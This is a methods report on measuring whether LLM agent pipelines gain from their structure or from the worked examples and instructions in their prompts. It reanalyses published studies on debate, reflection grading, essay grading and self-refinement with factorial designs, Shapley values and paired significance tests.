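# Separating scaffolding gains from in-context learning in LLM agent pipelines: few-shot and fine-tuned baselines as controls

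## Why a pipeline's score does not show what caused it

An LLM pipeline is a system that completes a task through several model calls, tool calls or both, in an order set by code or by the model. For example, one call might draw up a plan, the next carry it out, and another check the result. Developers usually test a pipeline against a single plain prompt, but the two rarely differ in design alone. The pipeline's prompts often contain worked examples and longer instructions, it uses more computation, and it sometimes runs on a stronger model. Any of these differences could raise the score, yet developers tend to credit the design. Finding out what produced the gain requires controls, which are comparison systems that have one suspected cause but lack the structure under test.

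A study of school geometry shows how a pipeline can combine several possible causes of a gain. In *Do Multi-Agents Solve Better Than Single?*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2025) tested models on Geometry3K, a set of high-school questions with diagrams. With the plain prompt, one model answered from the diagram and the question. In the pipeline, an "interpreter" model turned the diagram into formal statements about the figure, and a "solver" model then worked from those statements and the question. Qwen-2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, scored 53.24% with the plain prompt and 60.07% as the pipeline's solver. Sobhani and colleagues attribute gains like this one to the structure that explicit intermediate statements add.

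The interpreter in that pipeline, however, was Gemini-2.0-Flash, a far stronger model. Gemini alone scored 85.19% with the plain prompt, so anyone able to run the pipeline could have gained another 25 points by giving Gemini the whole question. With Gemini in both roles, the pipeline scored slightly lower, at 83.86%. Two other solvers scored 70.05% and 79.53% when Gemini read the diagrams, but 35.77% and 42.26% when the 7B Qwen read them. Neither comparison includes a run with Qwen-2.5-VL 7B in both roles, which would settle what caused the 6.8-point gain. Still, the most likely explanation is that a weak model did better because a strong one had read the diagram for it.

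Worked examples could not have affected that result, since neither side's prompts contained any. In other systems, they are the main suspected cause. *AGENTiGraph* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, credits "structured, multi-step reasoning and modular design" for its pipeline's lead, but the pipeline's prompts also contain examples.

### Calls, prompts, examples and scaffolds

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and returns another text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes a call to the model as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same from call to call, and nothing from one call carries over to the next unless the next prompt includes it.

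The prompt can still change what the model does. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then stops after "goodbye". A capable model supplies the French word. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to a task from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each solved case in the prompt is an example, which many authors call a demonstration, exemplar or shot. A few-shot prompt has a handful of examples, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled cases, which changes its weights, so the effect lasts from call to call.

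The scaffold, also called the harness, is everything around the model in a pipeline: the steps, roles, routing, tools, memory and stopping rules. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides it into six components, which handle what the model observes, what goes into its context, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and verification. A scaffold may run a single agent (one model working in one context) or a multi-agent system (several model instances that pass messages to each other).

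Here, structure means only the part of the scaffold that divides the work into steps or roles, not the examples and instructions in the prompts of those steps. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does not make this distinction. It defines the action of a pipeline-based agent as a = f_pipeline(π_θ), where π_θ is the model's own behaviour and f_pipeline can be either a workflow or a prompt. Under that definition a few-shot prompt already counts as a pipeline, so the effect of the prompt cannot be separated from the effect of the pipeline.

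### What changes when a pipeline replaces a prompt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, criticize existing evaluations of multi-agent systems for comparing designs with different prompts, tools or computational budgets, "precluding clean causal attribution". Their list is incomplete, since six things commonly change at once.

| What changes | How it comes in with the pipeline | Control that isolates it |
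| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Solved cases sit in the prompts of individual steps | One few-shot prompt with the same examples; also the pipeline without its examples |
| Instructions | Role descriptions, definitions and format rules that the plain prompt lacks | One prompt containing the same guidance |
| Information and tools | Search, code execution or documents that the plain prompt never had | A single agent with the same tools and documents |
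| Calls and tokens | Several calls per case, and more generated text | The same budget without the steps, for instance through self-consistency: sampling several answers from one prompt and taking the majority |
| Model | A stronger model handles one of the steps | The same model on both sides, plus the strongest model alone |
| Structure | The work falls into steps or roles | Pipeline against single prompt, once everything above matches |

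Even a preregistered comparison of scaffolds can mix the effect of structure with the effect of tools. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that call for web browsing and file reading. The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. It scored 56% in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% in a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. The preregistered design called for a constant set of tools, but in the actual runs the ReAct baseline kept its own, a web browser where the other scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Comparisons with it therefore measure, in his words, "loop structure and tool surface jointly". The two scaffolds that did share their tools scored almost the same for Opus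 in his statistical model, at 1.20 and 1.29 log-odds above the baseline. Structure may well account for some of the 28 points, but the experiment cannot show how many.

Details that few researchers would report as a cause can also determine whether a pipeline appears to help or hurt. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) ran a five-role pipeline on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 500 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A direct prompt scored 75.0%. The pipeline scored 45.0% when its roles exchanged messages in JSON, a rigid data format, and 82.0% when they wrote plain text. Depending on which format they happened to pick, a researcher would have concluded that dividing the work lowers the score by 30 points or raises it by seven.

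### The scaffolding gain as a counterfactual

The quantity worth knowing is how much score would disappear if the structure went away and everything else stayed. Write S for the score of a system on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. The scaffolding gain is then

G = S(model, examples, instructions, information, compute, structure) − S(model, examples, instructions, information, compute, no structure).

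*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser version of this notation, S(m, c, j), for the score of model m in scaffold c under scorer j. This report splits c into separate arguments because c includes both examples and structure.

Published comparisons usually report something else. Let X stand for the model, examples, instructions, information and compute of the plain prompt, and X′ for those of the pipeline. The reported difference splits in two:

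S(X′, structure) − S(X, no structure) = [S(X′, structure) − S(X′, no structure)] + [S(X′, no structure) − S(X, no structure)].

The first bracket is the scaffolding gain. The second is what the plain prompt would have gained from the pipeline's examples, budget and so on, without any division of the work. Both brackets contain S(X′, no structure), the score of a system that many studies did not test. Without that score, a seven-point lead could reflect a scaffolding gain of seven points, no scaffolding gain, or a scaffolding loss outweighed by the gain from better examples.

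The same benchmark question can be run through both the pipeline and a control, so the control's score is measurable in principle. Building the control is harder. An instruction to check the planner's work makes no sense without a planner, so the researcher has to decide what replaces it. A single call also cannot easily use the budget of five calls, so the researcher has to choose how to use the rest. Two reasonable researchers could build different controls and report different gains for the same pipeline.

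The gain also depends on what is held fixed, especially the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers from the original code. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold and 51.3% in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent but only 82.1% in a third scaffold, OpenCode. With 39 tasks the intervals are wide (36% to 66% around the 51.3% figure), but GPT-5.4's 44-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. These comparisons change the whole scaffold, including tools and prompts, so none of the differences is a scaffolding gain in the strict sense, but they show why a gain measured with one model is a poor guide to the gain with another.

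### Where in-context learning shades into structure

The formula treats examples and structure as separate inputs, but the model receives both in its prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that because a call has no memory, earlier results have to go into the next prompt "as extra learning examples". In Kim and colleagues' formal definition of an agent, the history grows with each action and the observation that follows it, and the model uses that history to choose its next action.

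Sang and colleagues show the overlap in one equation. Let E be the designer's examples, q the question, r₁ to r_T the reasoning steps R that the model writes, and a the answer. The probability of the steps and the answer is

P(R, a | E, q) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | E, q, r₁…rₜ₋₁) · P(a | E, q, r₁…r_T).

The formula conditions what comes next on both the designer's examples and the model's own earlier steps, without marking who wrote which.

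Lampinen and colleagues go further and count as in-context learning any use of context that non-trivially improves later predictions. Few-shot prompting is then a narrow special case. Instructions also qualify, as do role prompts, such as a line that introduces the answer as the work of a masterful French translator. So does a planner's output that helps the next call. Under this definition, we can't say whether a gain comes from structure or from in-context learning, because much of the gain from structure comes through in-context learning.

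The narrower, practical question is how much of the gain comes from examples and instructions that the designer supplied. The designer wrote that text before the system saw the test case, so a researcher can copy it into a single prompt and run that prompt as the control. A plan that a planning step writes for a particular question exists only because the step ran, so it counts as part of the pipeline's structure.

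Some techniques are still hard to classify as either scaffolding or in-context learning. A pipeline may select different examples for each question from a set of solved cases, in which case the designer supplies the set but the scaffold selects from it. Reflexion, a design that van Duijn and colleagues describe, stores lessons from failed attempts and feeds them into later ones, so the system in effect writes its own teaching material. Researchers could put either technique in either category, provided they state which.

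Multi-step reasoning is poor evidence for the effect of a pipeline's structure, because a single model call can also produce it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gives the model examples with their intermediate steps written out, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 16% to 47% with a single prompt in early work that van Duijn and colleagues recount. Developers have since trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to reason in steps from a plain prompt without examples. Starace switched reasoning off for all five of his models, which keeps his comparison even but leaves open how much a separate planning step would add for a model that plans on its own.

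### Who needs the answer

Builders need to know what caused a pipeline's score to decide which parts are worth paying for. If the examples produced the gain, a few-shot prompt will deliver most of it with one call. In Prajapati and Mohite's GSM8K test, having the model answer and then revise its answer (two calls) scored 86.2%, above the best five-role result, and used 7.4 times fewer tokens. But the same method lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 96.3% to 66.5%, so builders also need to test the simpler method on their own task.

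Readers depend on the controls that researchers chose to run. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that the question of how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the base model "is rarely answered directly", and it varies the two independently on one set of tasks. This design separates the model's effect from the scaffold's, but it doesn't separate the effect of the examples inside the scaffold from that of the rest of the scaffold. A reader who wants to reuse the scaffold's idea with another model or task also needs to know how much the examples contributed.

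Evaluators, however, often want to attribute an ability to the model itself. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings from 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a given model in a given scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

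In an extreme case, the score contains no information about the model. Zhang and colleagues examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result, while the scorer checked the result's form without comparing it with the true records. When the researchers gave those decisions to the models and graded the records themselves, eight models' scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.974. Their rule is that evaluators should attribute a score to the model only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure. Otherwise, evaluators should give those decisions back to the model or report the score as the system's.

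## Crossing examples with structure: the basic experiment

The simplest way to separate the effect of examples from the effect of structure is to test every combination of the two. In this two-by-two factorial design, a researcher runs the single prompt and the pipeline on the same cases, each with and without examples, which produces four scores. Comparing a finished pipeline with a plain prompt uses only two of them.

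### The four scores

| | No examples | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompt | S₀₀ | S₀₁ |
| Pipeline | S₁₀ | S₁₁ |

The first index of each score S is 1 if the system has structure, and the second is 1 if it has examples. The quantities of interest are all differences between cells:

- Effect of structure without examples: S₁₀ − S₀₀
- Effect of structure with examples: S₁₁ − S₀₁
- Effect of examples on the single prompt: S₀₁ − S₀₀
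- Effect of examples on the pipeline: S₁₁ − S₁₀
- Interaction: (S₁₁ − S₀₁) − (S₁₀ − S₀₀)

The interaction is how much the effect of structure changes when the researcher adds examples. Rearranging the terms gives (S₁₁ − S₁₀) − (S₀₁ − S₀₀), so it is also how much more examples help the pipeline than the single prompt. If it is zero, the two effects add up. A negative interaction means examples and structure partly replace each other, for instance because both teach the model the same thing about the task. A positive one means the pipeline makes better use of the examples than a single prompt does.

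Comparing a few-shot pipeline with a zero-shot prompt measures S₁₁ − S₀₀, which adds two effects together:

S₁₁ − S₀₀ = (S₀₁ − S₀₀) + (S₁₁ − S₀₁).

Suppose the plain prompt scores 60, the same prompt with examples scores 70, and the pipeline with examples scores 71. The pipeline leads the plain prompt by 11 points, but adding the examples to a single call would gain ten of them.

Which effect of structure matters depends on the user's situation. For someone who has a few solved cases, it is S₁₁ − S₀₁, since they would include those cases in a single prompt anyway, and for someone with a new task and no solved cases, it is S₁₀ − S₀₀. Neither difference is necessarily a scaffolding gain, because crossing examples with structure controls only for examples.

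It also helps to check what the model in each cell received. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) notes that smolagents, a framework for building agents, has worked examples in its built-in prompt, so a pipeline that uses this prompt contains examples even if the researcher adds none. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, describes the opposite mistake in his own early tests of whether a speech transcript in the prompt helps a model answer questions about videos. On two of the datasets, the "with transcript" runs contained no transcript, because nobody had made one for those clips and the code skipped the step without a warning. The results matched the runs without transcripts on all 400 questions.

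Structure can also remove information by accident. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested a scaffold that splits a question into parts for several workers. The splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options from nearly all of the workers' prompts. Measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points with that scaffold, while two scaffolds that did not split the question stayed within two points of a direct prompt.

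### Multi-agent debate: a lead that disappeared

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, ran the crossed experiment on multi-agent discussion. Several groups had reported that models reason better when they discuss a question with copies of themselves. In one version, Debate, three agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own, typically over three rounds. Wang and colleagues compared Debate with a single agent on 100 sampled questions each from ECQA (common sense) and GSM8K (school maths), and on all 460 questions of FOLIO-wiki (logical deduction). They used ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the numbers are useful mainly as a worked example.

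| Task | Single agent, no example | Single agent, example | Debate, no example | Debate, example | Effect of structure, without and with example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECQA | 63.00 | 67.00 | 67.00 | 65.00 | +4.00, −2.00 |
| GSM8K | 69.00 | 83.00 | 78.00 | 81.00 | +9.00, −2.00 |
| FOLIO-wiki | 70.22 | 76.09 | 70.00 | 75.65 | −0.22, −0.44 |
| Published average | 67.41 | 75.63 | 71.67 | 73.88 | +4.26, −1.75 |

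Debate led the single agent by an average of 4.26 points without an example but trailed by 1.75 with one. (The published average of 75.63 for debate with an example looks like a misprint, since the three task scores average 75.36. Using the published figure, debate trails by 1.48.) The interaction is about −6 points, because an example raised the single agent's score by 8.22 points and debate's by only 2.21. Comparing debate plus an example with a single agent without one would have shown a gain of 6.47 points, even though debate scored slightly lower than the single agent when both had the example.

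Other forms of discussion followed the same pattern. With an example added to the prompt, debate with six agents went from 1.97 points ahead of the single agent to 3.37 behind. Wang and colleagues' own design, CMD, in which agents discuss in groups and then vote, went from 3.34 ahead to 1.17 behind. MAD, which instructs agents to disagree with each other, was behind both with and without the example. Wang and colleagues concluded that discussion beats a single agent only when the prompt contains no example, and they suggest that other agents' answers supply perspectives that an example would otherwise provide. They also found that agents with the right answer sometimes gave it up after reading the others' wrong ones, which may be why debate could do harm once the single agent was strong.

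The result is less general than the averages suggest. Nearly all of the interaction comes from the two samples of 100 questions, and on FOLIO-wiki, the largest of the three sets, it is −0.22 points. Weighting questions equally, rather than tasks, shrinks the lead without an example to 1.8 points and the deficit with an example to 0.9 points.

The "example" condition also changed more than the example, at least on FOLIO-wiki. There, the prompt gained a detailed description of the question, a description of the answer format, and a solved example. Wang and colleagues also tested the two descriptions without the solved example, and the single agent scored 73.91 and the debate 70.22. So the single agent got 3.69 of its 5.87 extra points from the descriptions and 2.18 from the solved example, while the debate got almost nothing from the descriptions and 5.43 points from the solved example. With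 the descriptions held fixed, the example helped the debate more than it helped the single agent, the reverse of the pattern in the averages. The samples are too small to support either pattern on FOLIO-wiki, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on what a study counts as adding an example.

Later work on debate has also found mixed effects. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran six multi-agent workflows and a single-agent reference on GPT-4.1 across ten benchmarks. Compared with the single agent, debate scored 9.67 points higher on the programming test HumanEval but 1.96 points lower pooled across all ten benchmarks, and it used 1.39 times as many tokens.

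### Student reflections: two rubrics in one comparison

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent LLM Strategies for Automated Student Reflection Assessment*, found a similar reversal on a grading task. Students at Kyushu University wrote a short reflection after each weekly lecture, and GPT-4o scored each reflection from 0 to 3 for how specific it was. Three human evaluators scored all 1,498 reflections from one term, written by 107 students. The measure is the percentage of reflections on which the model and the humans gave exactly the same score.

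Adding examples raised the single agent's score from 74.9% to 82.8% and the multi-agent system's from 75.7% to 79.5%. The multi-agent structure thus raised the score by 0.8 points without examples and lowered it by 3.3 points with them, an interaction of −4.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that a single agent can fit the examples into one overall judgement, while a system that divides the work among several agents has trouble combining what each of them learns.

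However, the two systems used different scoring guidance. The single agent's prompt described each of the four score levels in general terms. The multi-agent system followed a decision tree, in which each agent answered one yes-or-no question about the reflection and the answers together determined the score. The apparent effect of structure could therefore be an effect of the rubric. Giving a single agent the whole decision tree in one prompt would help to separate the two, since one call can work through a few yes-or-no questions in order, but Li and colleagues did not run that control.

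A constant effect from the rubric alone would have shifted both structure effects equally and cancelled out of the interaction, but the examples differed too. The single agent saw a complete reflection with its final score for each of the four levels, while the agents in the tree saw reflections with the yes-or-no decision at their own node. The model can plausibly learn more about where the human evaluators draw the line between a 1 and a 2 from a full score than from a single yes or no. The single agent may therefore have gained twice as much from its examples because they were better.

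### Essay grading: the rules of the adjudicator

In the essay study, the multi-agent system still outperformed the single agent when both were given examples. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, had GPT-5.1 grade 450 essays by American secondary students on a scale from 1 to 6. The single agent read the official rubric and gave one overall score. In the multi-agent system, three specialists scored content, organization and language separately, each told to ignore the other two aspects, and a "Chairman" agent turned their reports into a final score. The few-shot versions used 12 graded essays, two for each score level.

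Idowu and Almasoud's main measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It penalizes a miss by the square of its size, so grading a 2 as a 5 counts nine times as much as grading it as a 3. They also report exact matches.

| | Single agent, no examples | Single agent, examples | Multi-agent, no examples | Multi-agent, examples |
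| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QWK | 0.5664 | 0.7165 | 0.5917 | 0.7453 |
| Exact matches out of 450 | 221 (49.11%) | 243 (54.00%) | 214 (47.56%) | 257 (57.11%) |

Structure raised QWK by 0.025 without examples and by 0.029 with them, while examples raised it by about 0.15 in either system, so the interaction is practically zero. If Idowu and Almasoud had compared only the full pipeline with the bare prompt, they would have found a gain of 0.179. A single few-shot prompt achieves about 84% of that gain with a quarter of the calls.

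The result is different for exact matches. The multi-agent system was seven essays behind without examples and 14 ahead with them, an interaction of 21 essays, or 4.7 percentage points, in favour of the pipeline. Both results are correct. QWK can rise when a system's errors get smaller, even if it scores no more essays exactly right, so an interaction can appear on one measure and not on another. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results.

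The more serious problem is that the Chairman's instructions included two scoring rules that were missing from the single agent's prompt, as Idowu and Almasoud describe it. Under the veto rule, a 1 from any specialist made the final score 1, and under the capping rule, a 2 from any specialist limited the final score to 2 or 3. Idowu and Almasoud credit these rules with the multi-agent system's success on weak essays, which accounts for its whole lead. With examples, the system matched the human score on 101 of the 150 essays that humans had graded 1 or 2, against 80 for the single agent. On the other 300 essays it matched fewer, 156 against 163.

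One would expect any rule that lowers scores to produce this pattern, with more exact matches among essays that deserve low scores and fewer among the rest. The data therefore do not show whether three specialists read essays better than one generalist, or whether a single agent that graded more harshly would have done just as well.

Two further runs, together with the existing ones, would cross the rules with the structure, just as the original experiment crossed examples with structure. One is a single call that scores content, organization and language separately and then applies the same veto and cap. (A few lines of code could apply them instead, though "2 or 3" would need a definite rule.) The other is the multi-agent system without the rules, with the Chairman simply weighing the three reports. Until someone does these runs, the gain can be attributed only to the whole system. Gringras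 applies this standard to his own scaffolds, attributing the effect of each to "the implemented package" because each has its own internal prompts.

### Credit depends on the order

When components interact, a figure such as "structure contributed 30% of the gain" depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. In Wang and colleagues' debate data, the total gain from a bare single agent to debate with an example is 6.47 points, which can be split in two ways using the same four scores. Adding structure first credits 4.26 points to structure and 2.21 to the example. Adding the example first credits 8.22 points to the example and −1.75 to structure.

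The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the choice by averaging over all possible orders. With two components there are only two orders, so the formula for structure is

φ(structure) = ½ [(S₁₀ − S₀₀) + (S₁₁ − S₀₁)],

and the formula for examples is

φ(examples) = ½ [(S₀₁ − S₀₀) + (S₁₁ − S₁₀)].

The two values always sum to S₁₁ − S₀₀. For debate, structure gets 1.25 points and the example 5.22. (With the corrected average for the single agent, structure gets 1.39.)

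| Study and measure | Structure added first | Structure added last | Structure, average | Examples, average | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, accuracy | +4.26 | −1.75 | +1.25 | +5.22 | +6.47 |
| Reflections, exact match | +0.8 | −3.3 | −1.25 | +5.85 | +4.6 |
| Essays, QWK | +0.025 | +0.029 | +0.027 | +0.152 | +0.179 |
| Essays, exact match | −1.6 | +3.1 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +8.0 |

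Examples account for most of the gain in every row. The average for structure is less informative. For the debate system it is 1.25 points, which combines a gain of about four points without an example and a loss of about two with one. A Shapley value is a reasonable way to summarize many components, but with only two it hides the experiment's most useful result, so a report should give both of the differences it averages.

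As components are added, the number of combinations grows quickly and averaging becomes harder to avoid. *A Game-Theoretic Evaluation Benchmark for Modular Attribution in LLM Agents* (2025) computes Shapley values for an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules by swapping default modules for test versions in every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 on/off combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured-reasoning instructions and reflection. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, tools had by far the largest Shapley value and planning had a negative one.

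Some effects in Liu's data also change sign depending on which other components are present. Over ten random seeds, adding structured reasoning to an agent with tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.215, but adding it to an agent with tools and reflection raised the score from 0.193 to 0.220. These changes are small compared with the variation between seeds, and a model with no interactions explains 92% of the variance across Liu's 32 combinations, largely because tools matter much more than the other components. Interactions may therefore often be minor. But few-shot examples were not among Liu's five components, so his experiment cannot show whether they replace any of the others.

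### Testing a difference on the same cases

Idowu and Almasoud's few-shot comparison, 257 exact matches against 243, is a typical size of result for a pipeline, and it is worth asking whether chance could produce it. If the two systems had graded separate sets of 450 essays, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.571 × 0.429 + 0.540 × 0.460) / 450] ≈ 0.033,

and the 95% interval would be 3.1 ± 6.5 percentage points. That is compatible with a loss of three points and with a gain of nearly ten.

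But both systems graded the same essays, so this calculation discards information. Many essays are easy for both systems or hard for both, and those essays cannot favour either one. The standard test for paired results is McNemar's, which uses only the cases on which exactly one system is right. Let b be the number that only the pipeline gets right and c the number that only the single prompt gets right. The test statistic is

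χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, show that the chance of detecting a real difference with this test depends on the number of cases, the size of the difference and how often the two systems agree.

For the essays, b − c is 14, but Idowu and Almasoud do not report b + c, the number of essays on which exactly one system matched the human score. Their counts for each score level only narrow it to between 28 and 378, and the conclusion varies a great deal within that range.

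| Essays only one system got right | Pipeline only, single agent only | Difference with 95% interval (points) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 21, 7 | 3.1 ± 2.3 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 32, 18 | 3.1 ± 3.1 | 0.048 |
| 84 | 49, 35 | 3.1 ± 4.0 | 0.13 |
| 150 | 82, 68 | 3.1 ± 5.3 | 0.25 |
| 222 | 118, 104 | 3.1 ± 6.5 | 0.35 |

The lead is significant only if the systems split on about 50 essays or fewer, or 11% of the total. The last row shows roughly what would happen if the two systems' errors were unrelated, and its interval is the same as the unpaired one. The true figure is probably in between. In one of Lin's comparisons, two versions of a video system with the same underlying model split on 37 of 200 questions, or 18.5%. At that rate, the essay graders would split on about 83 essays and the lead would not be significant. Four agents with different instructions may well disagree with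 a single agent more often than that.

The evidence on weak essays is stronger. The lead of 101 to 80 out of 150 is 14 percentage points, with an unpaired interval of about ±11, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The cause is still in doubt because of the veto and capping rules.

Publishing the result for every case, or at least b and c, lets any reader run the paired test. It also helps researchers plan how many cases they need. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the spread of the difference on a single case as √p_d for paired systems, where p_d is the share of cases on which they disagree. For independent samples, the spread is √(2p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. The required number of cases grows with the square of the spread. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.1-point lead, a researcher would need about 4,000 essays if the samples were independent, and about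 1,500 if both systems graded the same essays and disagreed on 18.5% of them. A small pilot run gives a first estimate of p_d.

Structure may still help even if its lead fails the significance test. To support the claim that it adds nothing, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which means choosing a margin in advance and showing that the confidence interval falls inside it. With 900 questions, Lin could rule out gains of five points from the frame-selection methods he tested on video, but not gains of three.

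Model outputs also vary from run to run. Liu's agent with tools alone scored 0.284 in his initial sweep but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds, a drop almost as large as its average lead over the agent with all five components. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for the number of answers drawn per question. Drawing more answers per question reduces run-to-run noise, but reducing the uncertainty from the choice of questions requires more questions.

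### Why interactions need more cases

An interaction is harder to measure than either effect of structure because it combines four uncertain scores instead of two. Suppose each system runs on the same number of cases n, the score on a single case has standard deviation σ, and the errors of the four systems are unrelated. The standard errors are then:

- Effect of structure at one level of examples: σ√(2/n)
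- Effect of structure averaged over both levels: σ/√n
- Interaction: 2σ/√n

The interaction's standard error is 1.4 times that of the effect at one level and twice that of the average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many cases.

Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes an interaction half the size of the average effect. Its standard error is twice as large, so its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the average effect's, and compensating takes 4² = 16 times the sample. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Estimates of the interaction that reached significance would exaggerate its size, on average by a factor of more than three.

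The factor of 16 depends on how much the effect differs between groups. In Gelman's examples, detecting the interaction requires 16 times the sample needed for the average effect when the effect is 25 in one group and 15 in the other, four times when the effects are 30 and 10, and no larger a sample when they are 40 and 0. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases the sample size on whether the second factor reverses, removes or only weakens the effect. In pipelines, the interaction is easier to detect if examples eliminate or reverse the benefit of structure. If they reduce it by a third, an experiment of ordinary size will probably miss the change. In a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required number of patients rises from 664 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 standard deviations.

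These formulas give wide intervals for the three studies. If we treat the cells as independent samples, the interaction is about −6 ± 9 points for debate, −4.1 ± 4.2 for reflections and +4.7 ± 9.2 for exact matches on essays, so all three intervals include zero. Paired data would probably narrow them, but accounting for the 14 reflections each student wrote would widen the interval for that study. The other discussion designs that Wang and colleagues tested add little support because they all share the same two single-agent scores. If the single agent happened to do badly without the example or well with it, every design would show the same reversal. The evidence that examples helped the single agent is stronger, with gains of 8.2 ± 6.2 points for debate and 7.9 ± 2.9 for reflections.

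The reflection data do not establish that examples changed the effect of structure. The effect is 0.8 ± 3.1 points without examples, which is not significant, and −3.3 ± 2.8 with them, which is. However, the only valid test for an interaction is of the change between these effects, and the interval for that change just includes zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists inferring an interaction from a difference in significance among the reasons why so many underpowered studies of interactions appear to succeed.

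Small samples can even get the sign of the interaction wrong. Lin tested two ways of choosing video frames, each with and without a transcript after the question. On his first 200 questions, the transcript added 1.5 points with evenly spaced frames and 3.0 points with frames picked for relevance, which suggested that the two improvements reinforced each other. On all 900 questions, it added 1.6 points with evenly spaced frames and 0.4 points with frames picked for relevance.

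When the results for individual cases are available, the test is simple. For each case i, the researcher computes

dᵢ = (s₁₁ − s₀₁) − (s₁₀ − s₀₀),

where each s is 1 if that system got the case right and 0 if it did not. The average of the dᵢ is the interaction, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. This takes full advantage of the pairing and works equally well for scores that are not simply right or wrong.

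The shortage of cases is avoidable for essay grading. Detecting a 4.7-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 3,600 essays if the four cells were independent, and probably fewer with pairing. Idowu and Almasoud drew their 450 essays from a corpus of 24,278.

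## Building a few-shot control strong enough to count

The crossed experiment depends heavily on one of its four systems, the single prompt with examples. If the researcher writes that prompt carelessly, its score S₀₁ is too low, and the estimated effect of structure, S₁₁ − S₀₁, is too high by the same amount. In the earlier illustration, the pipeline scored one point higher than the few-shot prompt. If a hastily written prompt had scored six points lower, the structure would have appeared to add seven points.

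### A seven-call loop and one missing sentence

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a self-correction method, is a clear example. A model answers, comments on its own answer and revises it, several times. One test, CommonGen-Hard, asks for a coherent text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The score measures how many of the concepts the text covers. A single call scored 44.0, and the seven-call loop scored 67.0.

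Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the prompt for the first answer did not clearly tell the model to use every concept. The loop's feedback step made up for this by asking the model which concepts were missing. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt ("Write a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts") and tested both versions on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

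| Prompt for the first answer | One call | Seven-call loop | Effect of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
| With the requirement stated | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

The added sentence raised the single call's score by 28.8 points, more than three times what the loop had added. Once the first prompt stated the requirement, the loop lowered the score. The figures of 44.0 and 67.0 come from Madaan and colleagues' own run, so the rerun gives the fairer comparison.

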